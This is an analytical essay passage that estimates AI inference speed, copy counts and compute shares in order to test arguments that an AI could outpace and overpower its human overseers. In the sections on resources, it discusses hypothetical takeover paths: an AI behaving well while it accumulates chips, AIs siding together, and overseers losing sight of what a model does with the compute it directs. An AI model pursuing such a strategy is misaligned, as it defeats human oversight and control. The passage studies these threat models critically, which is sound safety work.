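*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a fuller model of these delays. It adds the time spent on arithmetic, reading the language model from memory, and sending data between chips to *latency*, the fixed delay in starting any operation, however small. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), illustrates how these times combine.

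A model with 70 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token, or 140 billion in all. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds. But the chip also has to read every parameter from memory. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 140 gigabytes, and an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so reading them takes 42 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. (An H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so this calculation assumes a chip with the same speed but more memory.) Operators therefore process up to about 300 requests together, using each parameter for all of them every time it is read. This makes the text much cheaper to generate but doesn't deliver it any sooner.

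To speed up a single reply, an operator has to split the model among several chips, so that each reads only part of it. The chips must then combine their partial results about four times per layer, or about 320 times per token for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. Latency matters much more here than the amount of data, which is small when few requests share a pass. Epoch AI's short summary *Inference Economics of Language Models* reports that, with one standard method on a machine with eight H100s, combining even a single byte takes 30 microseconds.

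Erdil's simplified formula assumes a faster method, with a delay of $h$, about one microsecond, each time data hops from chip to chip. For a model with $L$ layers and $r$ rounds of combining per layer, split among $N$ chips, the time per token is

$$t(N) = 2Lrh\left(\sqrt{N}-1\right) + \frac{pP}{NB}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $p$ the bytes in each, and $B$ the rate at which one chip reads memory. The first term is the wait for other chips, and it grows as chips are added. The second is the reading time, which shrinks. For Llama 3 70B the formula gives:

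| Chips | Reading memory | Waiting for other chips | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |

Running the model on more than 26 H100 chips makes it slower, so even an operator with unlimited money could not exceed the speed limit by adding more of them. The formula is crude, but in 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips served this model at about 150 tokens a second, not far below the limit.

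At the best number of chips, the minimum time per token is roughly

$$3\,(Lrh)^{2/3}\left(\frac{pP}{B}\right)^{1/3}$$

Because of the cube root, making memory eight times as fast only doubles the speed. Larger models also tend to have more layers. When Erdil includes this, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. Versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model by the square-root rule gives 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

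The simplified formula gives a maximum of 56 tokens a second for GPT-4, assuming the architecture that outside analysts had reported. That is close to the 2024 post's estimate of 50, but the post's figure depended on how long each multiplication takes, while the main limit in Erdil's model is the time chips spend waiting for one another.

Operators can partly get around the limit with *speculative decoding*. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, which it replaces with its own. A statistical rule for accepting tokens ensures that the text is as good as if the large model had written it alone. If each token has an 80% chance of passing, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding roughly doubles a large model's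 speed at the same cost and raises GPT-4's maximum to 106.

### What faster service costs

Speed becomes expensive long before an operator reaches the maximum. Faster service means fewer requests in each pass, so fewer customers share the cost of the chips. Erdil calculates that 100 H100s could serve GPT-4 to 213 requests at once, at 61 tokens a second each, for $4.53 per million tokens. An operator would have to devote 460 chips to a single request to reach 106 tokens a second. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour per chip, that would cost about $2,400 per million tokens, more than 500 times as much for 74% more speed.

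In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt forecast how fast leading language models would be in 2030. He took human thought to run at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second, which was almost exactly how fast GPT-4 wrote in April 2023. His median forecast was five times human speed, with a middle range from half to twenty times. He added that splitting the work more finely among chips should make a model $k^2$ times faster for $k$ times the cost per operation. An operator who paid five times as much per operation could therefore make the model another 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed.

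Epoch AI considers latency crucial to explaining why nobody serves language models much faster. It agrees that without this constraint, operators could keep quadrupling the speed each time they doubled the cost.

Prices since then show both patterns. Willison (2026) records that in August 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot launched a version of its Kimi K2 model that was four times as fast for twice the price, as Steinhardt's rule predicts. But this was an introductory price, which Moonshot planned to raise to four times the usual rate a month later. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, customers could get GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times its usual speed for twice the price. These premiums reflect demand and scarce capacity as well as engineering, so they are only a rough guide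 to the cost of providing faster models.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* described a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model at the time, at up to 750 tokens a second. That is up to 14 times the model's standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Such speeds had previously required a smaller model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a cut-down version of OpenAI's main coding model that passed 1,200 tokens a second in February.

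Ultrafast runs on chips from the American company Cerebras, which had already served a very large open model at a similar speed that spring. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured that model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. That was 23 times as fast as the median and 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs (chips such as the A100 and H100).

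Most users get much slower output. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable OpenAI model, generates 84 tokens a second even in Fast mode. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports 78 tokens a second for one of the strongest open models.

| Model and service | Tokens a second | Multiple of human thought | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 6 | $20 (promotional) |
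| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | $3.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | 10 | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | limited preview |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 116 | no public price |

By November, OpenAI was selling Ultrafast for its newest models too. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million tokens written in standard mode and $120 in Ultrafast, with the Ultrafast price rising to $240 in March 2027. If Astra also reached 750 tokens a second in Ultrafast, one instance writing without a break would cost $324 an hour, and $648 after the rise. That is affordable for urgent work, but running thousands of instances would be expensive.

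By this measure, standard service had reached Steinhardt's 2030 figure by 2026, and the fastest services were approaching his figure of 125. They cost three to six times as much as standard service, close to the five times he expected, though their speed came from a different kind of chip rather than from spreading the work over more GPUs.

### How the hardware passed the ceiling

Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many chips. Cerebras (2026) explains that it uses the whole wafer as one chip the size of a dinner plate, with 900,000 processing cores. The wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside those cores and can read it at 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times the rate of an H100 GPU. This avoids most of the time GPUs spend reading the model from memory.

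Cerebras's wafer design also removes most of the waiting. A leading model doesn't fit on one wafer, so each wafer holds a block of consecutive layers, and a token's data passes through the wafers in order. Kimi K2.6 takes about 20 of these systems, so each token needs about 19 hand-offs between machines, compared with 320 rounds of combining for Llama 3 70B on GPUs. While one user's token is on the fifth wafer, other users' tokens can occupy the rest, so little of the hardware sits idle.

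Some of the speed comes from changes in the models. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to produce each token. It is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that each layer contains many alternative blocks and uses only a few for each token. Cerebras keeps all of a layer's blocks on the same wafer, so choosing among them requires no traffic between machines. It also uses speculative decoding.

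The 2024 ceiling therefore applied to a particular kind of hardware, running models in a particular way. Cerebras made each step much shorter, but the reasoning behind the ceiling still holds, because even on a wafer each layer has to wait for the one before it.

### One speed, measured two ways

Tokens per second measure how fast a model writes, but people don't think in tokens, so one way to compare the two is to convert human thought into tokens. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts human thought at 380 words a minute, as Steinhardt does, or about 8.4 tokens a second. On that basis, Ultrafast, at 750 tokens a second, is about 90 times as fast as a person, and standard service is about 6 times as fast.

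The other way is to compare how long people and AI systems take to do the same job. Epoch AI looked at software tasks that the research group METR had timed people doing. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Generating that many tokens would take 2.2 to 22 minutes at 750 tokens a second, and from about half an hour to more than five hours at 54 tokens a second.

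| | Ultrafast (750 a second) | Standard (about 54 a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with human thought | 90 times as fast | 6 times |
| By task, at 100,000 tokens per human hour | 27 times | 2 times |
| By task, at 1,000,000 tokens per human hour | 3 times | 0.2 times |

Under the least favourable assumption, the standard service is five times slower than a person, even before counting time spent waiting for tools. The fastest service is 3 to 90 times faster than a person, depending on the assumption.

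The two measures differ because an hour of human thought comes to only about 30,000 tokens at 380 words a minute, while GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many for an hour's worth of work. A model has to write out much of its reasoning, including failed attempts, while an experienced programmer may see what is wrong without putting it into words. For translation, however, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than the equivalent human thinking time would amount to.

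The figure for human thought is uncertain too. It comes from research on inner speech, which is mostly fragments. Writing these fragments out as full sentences raises the rate to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. Ultrafast would then be only 8 times as fast as a person, and standard service would be slower than a person. A model's written reasoning is closer to full sentences than to fragments, so this comparison is at least as fair as the usual one.

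A third measure, OpenAI's GDPval test, points the other way. It gives models realistic office assignments and compares their work with that of professionals. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that leading models did the tasks about a hundred times faster than the experts, counting only the models' running time. At 50 tokens a second, that would be about 1,800 tokens for each hour of an expert's work, a tiny fraction of what the software tasks needed. Experts presumably spent much of their time typing, formatting and checking, most of which a model skips when it writes a document in one go. Judges rated the best model's work as good as the expert's, or better, in just under half of cases, so some of the speed came from producing work that somebody would have to fix.

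Cerebras later found that Ultrafast finished a sample of the same kind of assignments 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On hard exam questions, where the model spends most of its time writing, it was 6.9 times as fast. Both figures are well below 14, partly because some of each task doesn't involve the model and partly, no doubt, because 14 is a maximum. If the 5.6-fold speedup multiplied GDPval's hundredfold lead, the combined lead would be more than 500-fold, although combining results from different models is risky.

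Task times are the better guide for the argument about overseers because they measure finished work, but they vary widely by task. A system that drafts a report hundreds of times faster than a person may debug a program only three times faster, so an overseer would have to know what kind of work an unwanted plan involved to estimate how quickly the system could carry it out. The token counts date from 2025, and newer models may need fewer tokens for the same job or use more to do it better.

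### The distance to 10,000, and to the story

Critch's film slows time by a factor of 26, which roughly matches Ultrafast's speed advantage over people on a favourable software task. The versions of the argument that rely on speed require a much larger advantage. At 90 times human speed, the captives in Yudkowsky's story would have nine months in their captors' three days. Their forty years of work on the first five frames would take more than five months of outside time at that speed, and thirteen years at 3 times human speed.

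Bostrom's ratio of ten million doesn't carry over to the speed of thought because a language model needs more consecutive steps than a brain, and each step takes many clock ticks. A brain that performs about a hundred consecutive steps a second uses about 12 of them for each token's worth of thought, while an 80-layer model performs 320 matrix multiplications. At the standard speed of 54 tokens a second, each multiplication would take about 58 microseconds, or more than 100,000 ticks of a 2-gigahertz clock. Better engineering can remove much of this delay, as the wafers have shown, but it can't make a step take less than one tick. Ten million times the speed of human thought would be 84 million tokens a second, which leaves a 2-gigahertz chip about 24 ticks per token to get through all 80 layers. No language model that works through its layers one token at a time could do that.

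Thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person would require 84,000 tokens a second, or about 300 ticks per layer. No leading model comes close, but some hardware is much nearer than Ultrafast. In February 2026, as Willison records, the Canadian startup Taalas built a chip with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, fixed in its circuits. It runs at 17,000 tokens a second, about 2,000 times the usual figure for human thought. But the model is small and was a year and a half old by then, and Taalas had to store its parameters at low precision. Changing the model means making a new chip, which few developers would want to do for a leading model they may replace within months.

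In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen guesses that a programming task that took a 70-billion-parameter model 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware could eventually take about 10 milliseconds. The gains would come from cooling chips harder, building the model into the circuits, shortening its written reasoning, and designing programming languages that need fewer tokens. Some models already avoid writing one token at a time. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion starts with noise and refines a whole passage in several steps, and Willison measured it at 857 tokens a second in 2025.

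Gwern's estimate is a guess, and several of the suggested methods would reduce quality somewhat. But if it is roughly right, a 150-fold speedup on hardware that already ran a modest model at 1,500 tokens a second would let that model complete a short programming task more than 10,000 times as fast as a human. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is therefore physically plausible for some kinds of thinking on purpose-built machines. For the fastest leading model of 2026, it is about a hundred times too high even when the model is compared with inner speech, and several hundred to several thousand times too high on METR's software tasks.

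## How many copies can run, and who holds more computing power?

The fastest leading models of 2026 are much slower than the argument requires, but developers can run them in very large numbers. A few million instances running at roughly human speed would outnumber the staff of any company. But the premise about resources requires the system to have more thinking power than its overseers and everything they can call on, and so far people own all the chips.

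### Why one training run pays for many copies

Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, three times as many as generating a token. Chips that can train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days can therefore do enough arithmetic to generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 100, or 450 billion a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so in theory the chips could produce as many tokens as 1.9 million people thinking full-time. The real number would be several times lower, because chips generating one token at a time are idle for much of the time while data loads from memory.

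The copies share one set of parameters, and each "copy" is a separate stretch of text that the model is continuing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for the model Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A conversation with 8,000 tokens of input adds only 280 megabytes, which hold a record of the earlier text that the model uses at every step. In an idealised calculation, the rack reaches its maximum output at about 870 simultaneous conversations.

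Longer inputs reduce these numbers sharply. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second all the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the end of 2025, could generate if they ran only this model. They could generate 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is more like a long programming job. So an estimate of how many copies the world can run may change by a factor of 40 depending on how much input each copy has to process at once.

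### Karnofsky's several hundred million

The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who published it in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky imagined that the first AI able to do roughly any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of such a system partly from the human brain, he assumed that training would take $10^{30}$ operations and that one copy would need $10^{14}$ operations a second:

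$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

With as much computing power as the training took, the developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky called this a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

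The result depends entirely on the ratio between two very uncertain numbers, the amount of computation used in training and the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would cut the total to about 30 million. Using all of her central assumptions would instead increase the total, because they also imply a much larger training run. A training run of $10^{30}$ operations is far larger than any completed so far. The chips that OpenAI used for inference in late 2025 would have needed about 270 years to perform that many operations at their usual rate.

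If human-level AI arrives sooner, it will probably come from a smaller training run and start with fewer copies. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the largest training run finishing in early 2027 to use about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing each copy needs, that would be enough to run six million copies for a year.

### Fewer copies at first

Karnofsky's method also assumes that a fixed rate of computing is enough for human-level thought. Developers have since found that models do better on hard problems if they write out much more reasoning before answering, which means each answer takes more computing. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that there may therefore be enough computing power to run only a few copies of the first systems that match top experts.

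Greenblatt started from OpenAI's spending on computing, which he put at about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour. If this tripled every year, it would reach $15 million an hour in three years. He then supposed that the first expert-level AI would cost ten times as much as a human expert paid $300 an hour, and that it could work about four times as many hours in a week:

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000$$

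That is 20,000 human equivalents, about the size of a large university's staff.

The spending part of this forecast has held up well. Two years of tripling gives $5.1 million an hour. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour. The tenfold cost is a guess. Models are much cheaper than people on work they already do well. Epoch AI put the cost of an hour's worth of programming at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for an engineer. But Greenblatt is talking about work at the edge of what a model can do, where the last bit of ability may take an enormous amount of reasoning.

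Greenblatt did not expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini, which came out a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million. Greenblatt thought real scarcity might last three months or less. By the time expert-level copies were plentiful, the developer could also spend heavily on a small number that were better than any expert. Overseers might then have only a short period with few copies to watch before they had to watch both groups at once.

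### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to count the AI workers that OpenAI could already deploy. It estimated the company's daily token output in two ways.

One estimate started from the hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference. An *H100 equivalent* is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer chip that does 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3. Together these could do about $10^{25}$ operations a day, allowing for the time chips sit idle or wait for memory. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

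The other method started from usage. ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, including hidden reasoning, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for other companies' use of the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate from combining the two methods was 19 trillion.

How many workers this represents depends on how many tokens a day's work takes:

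| What counts as one person's working day | Tokens | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of thought at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Eight hours of METR's software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Eight hours of METR's software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million copies, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The range is so wide that we can conclude little more than that the number is probably in the millions.

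These workers are units of work, so their number differs from the number of instances running at any moment. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each instance wrote 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2026, about 4 million would be writing at once, day and night.

The figure also covers only tasks that the model can do, so a company with 7 million digital workers can't necessarily replace one good office manager. This limitation was still serious a year later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 its researchers gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models real tasks from their own office, and none met the standard the researchers expect of an employee.

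### Bringing the count up to date

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides a newer and better estimate of the hardware. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, split about evenly between inference and research (which includes training). That leaves about 870,000 for inference, 1.8 times the earlier figure. If each token takes the same amount of computing power, output would rise from 19 trillion to about 34 trillion tokens a day, and the median estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 13 million.

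The same arithmetic gives a rough number for the other large American developers, if each of them also uses half its chips for inference and runs a model about as costly as GPT-5:

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
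| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 million |

The total is about 45 million, roughly the number of people who work in Germany. The uncertainty about tokens per working day affects every row, so the total could easily be ten times lower or higher.

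Extending this estimate to the end of 2026 takes more guesswork. In May, Epoch AI expected the computing capacity of OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold during the year. That would give OpenAI around 7 million H100 equivalents, enough to run about 50 million digital workers at GPT-5's cost per token. But OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If costs rose in proportion to prices, running the newer model would offset the year's growth in capacity, and OpenAI could still run about 13 million workers. Those workers would be considerably more capable, so OpenAI has in effect chosen to improve its workers rather than increase their number.

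### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In its supplement on computing, Dean forecast that the leading company would then run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing capacity. The supplement's table gives a lower figure of 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. That is about 50 times human speed by the usual measure, but about 32 times by Dean's own, which assumes that people think at ten words a second.

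Dean also shows how an operator can run fewer copies at higher speed. Suppose the operator has 1,000 of the specialised inference chips Dean expects in 2027, each with the computing power of 100 H100s, and a model with 10 trillion parameters. It could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or spread the model more thinly across the chips and run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The second option makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output by more than 90%. An operator therefore can't get the most copies and the highest speed from the same chips at once, and anyone who combines the two in an estimate needs to show that there is enough hardware for both.

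Hardware growth has so far followed the forecast closely. Dean projected that the world would have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading company to use an average of one million during 2025, and OpenAI went from about 390,000 to 1.74 million over that year. He projected that the leading company would use 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast is for its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. Twelve gigawatts would run about 11 million H100 equivalents with chips as efficient as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, and more with newer ones.

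Speed is no obstacle either, since the fastest service of 2026 already exceeds 430 tokens a second. Providing that speed to 600,000 copies at once is harder. Together they would write 258 million tokens a second, which is only slightly more than OpenAI's estimated output in October 2025, but their model would use all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token. (Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion.) Dean forecasts that the company will spend $45 billion on computing in that quarter, and 6% of that is $2.7 billion, or about $1.30 per million tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI charged 30 times that for its best model at standard speed. A list price includes profit and the cost of reading the customer's input, so the real gap is smaller, but the forecast still requires costs to fall steeply within a year. Dean expects this to happen because AI systems will make their own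 successors much more efficient. Unlike the forecast of chips, which is based on ordinary industry trends, the forecast of copies therefore partly assumes the rapid progress that the copies are supposed to bring about.

### titotal's objection

An AI that runs many copies of itself may still have less computing power than its overseers. Commenting on the animation of "That Alien Message", scripted by Arthur Frost, titotal objected that the story's humans, who stand in for the AI, have a universe to compute with, while a real AI has only "whatever scraps we give it". Humanity will therefore tend to have more computing resources than the AI until the AI has taken over part of the world, which titotal considers a large part of the difficulty. This makes it misleading to imagine the AI spending thousands of years on experiments in the time its captors take to blink. titotal adds that any real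 AI will share the world with many other, independent AIs.

If this is right, the argument from resources is nearly circular, because an AI can't use resources to take power if it can only get them by taking power. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a resource and which side it belongs to.

Epoch AI uses a common estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the same as an H100 chip. The world's 8 billion people would then equal 8 billion H100s, about 500 times the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. By this measure, titotal is clearly right about the present. But the measure may undervalue the chips. When Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI's inference chips in October 2025, the result was equivalent to only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of the 7 million that the token method gave. (The post says 500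 times fewer, which doesn't match its own figures.) By the token method, all the world's operating chips could do the work of around 230 million people, compared with about 5 billion people of working age.

Most people are also busy with things other than overseeing AI. Frontier AI companies employ something like 10,000 people in total, and only some of them watch what the models do. The other billions of people count as the overseers' resources in an open conflict, but not while nobody has noticed a problem.

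The companies that make leading models own little of the computing hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from such companies, and that Google's AI lab can't use much of Google's own capacity because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, from its competitor xAI. OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's operating chips at the end of 2025, and the five largest developers together probably used less than half.

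A single misbehaving model would therefore start out with a small minority of the chips, and the owner of the data center could cut off its power. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that the comparison should be between all AIs and all humans. The chips that others own are mostly running AI too, and if those systems sided with the misbehaving model, a balance between companies would not help anyone. This is probably the most important disagreement about resources, and counting chips can't resolve it, because the same chips could add to either side depending on whether the AI running on them works for the overseers.

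**Chips that the developer assigns to the model.** OpenAI's roughly 870,000 inference chips were about 5% of the world's operating total. They ran several different models for around a billion users, so most instances were busy answering users' questions and weren't free for other work. A smaller share goes to AI research inside the company, the use that worries people most. Dean assumed that running AI researchers would take 3% of the leading company's capacity in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 6% in 2027.

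**Chips that a model could direct unsupervised** matter most to the argument, but they are also the category with the least public data. A model that plans experiments directs many more chips than it runs on. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, running the AI researchers takes 6% of the company's computing capacity, research experiments take 35%, and generating training data takes 22%. If the AI researchers decide how all of that is used, they direct 63% of the company's capacity, while the systems that monitor AI get 4%.

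Real companies may supervise such work much more closely than that implies, or less closely. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow down soon. These figures measure how much work researchers delegate, not how much of that work anyone checks.

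### People keep handing over more

The main reply to titotal is that humanity starts ahead but the balance is shifting toward AI. An AI doesn't have to seize chips if people buy them for it. In Cold Takes's default scenario, companies run huge numbers of AIs and connect them to the rest of the economy because it is profitable. A patient AI would only need to behave well while its numbers grew.

Leading AI companies' computing power is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips, which are used to make better AI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly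 $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing capacity to meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them is growing 3.4-fold.

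This growth can't continue for long without changing the economy. The leading companies have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that if two developers that together held 20% of the world's computing capacity quadrupled theirs every year while the world's tripled, they would hold 80% within five years and would then have to slow to the pace of chip production. Investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If the world's stock of chips nevertheless kept growing between 2.5-fold and threefold a year, it would match 8 billion brains in 2031 or 2032, counting one H100 as one brain. titotal's objection seems right about the 2020s, but it may not hold for long after that.

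The reply is weaker on what "handing over" means. A company that gives a model a million chips can usually take them back. In the meantime it gets the model's work, some of which it could use to monitor other models. The chips become the AI's own resource only when the overseers can no longer tell what it is doing with them or can't afford to stop it. The second condition becomes more likely each year as revenue grows, because a company that earns most of its income from a model will be very reluctant to switch it off.

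Karnofsky argues that limiting AI to a small share of the chips would not remove the problem either. The rest of the world's computers would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder", available to any system that could rent them or break in. Renting 1,000 H100s, less than a ten-thousandth of the world's chips, costs roughly $20 million a year at $2 to $3 an hour per chip. By Epoch AI's method, they could do the work of about 15,000 people, which is more than all the leading AI companies employ.

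## How much does faster thinking speed up results in the world?

Even fifteen thousand digital workers would finish a project sooner only if thinking was the bottleneck. The argument that a faster AI could dominate its overseers therefore depends on thinking replacing most of the waiting for physical tests, or at least greatly shortening it. This already happens in some fields but has hardly begun in others.

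### Amdahl's law

*Amdahl's law* is the rule that the part of a task left at its old speed limits how much faster the whole can become. Suppose a share $p$ of a task's time speeds up by a factor of $s$ while the rest stays as it was. The whole task then becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times faster. The bottom of the fraction is the new duration as a share of the old one: the slow part still takes $1-p$, and the fast part now takes only $p/s$.

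Take a project of 100 days, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 waiting for test results. A hundredfold speed-up cuts the thinking to 0.9 days, so the project takes 10.9 days and runs about 9 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave the 10 days of waiting, and a factor of 10. If only one day in the hundred is waiting, a thousandfold speed-up makes the project about 91 times as fast. (Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip is the same sum, with two thirds of the time speeding up tenfold.)

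| Share of the task that speeds up | Whole task, if that share runs 10 times faster | 100 times | 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

The dispute over thinking speed therefore matters a great deal only for work that is almost entirely thinking. In the project with 10 days of waiting, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would finish less than a day ahead of one running at 100 times.

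Parallel copies run into a similar limit. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg explains it using a task's *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. One processor needs 1,023 additions to sum 1,024 numbers. With 512 processors, the numbers can be added in pairs, then the results added in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. If each processor adds two numbers at a time, more processors can't reduce the number of rounds. Extra processors hardly help in calculating how three planets move under each other's gravity, because every position depends on the one before.

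### A year in a sealed room

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* tests the value of speed with a room borrowed from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. The door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so time inside runs 365 times faster. Gwern asked what people would do with a real one, and could think of surprisingly little.

People inside still age, so a student who went in for ten days could come out with two or three doctorates but would be ten years older, having spent that time in something close to a maximum-security prison. Nothing enters or leaves during the year, so if a researcher's hard drive fails in the first week, or a question comes up that one email would settle, the work may have to wait until the door opens. If a group makes a mistake, nobody outside can point it out during that time.

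Gwern imagines Google shutting its Android programmers in a room where a year passes for every day outside, then collecting a year's worth of new code the next day. The company would still have to test the code in real conditions, review it and send it to customers, all at the usual pace. A hedge fund might pay well for a year's head start on its rivals. Wine would age faster in the room, and engineers could find out in about 27 years whether a clock runs for 10,000 years. These last two uses depend on the room speeding up physical processes as well as thought. A fast mind in an ordinary data centre would speed up only thought.

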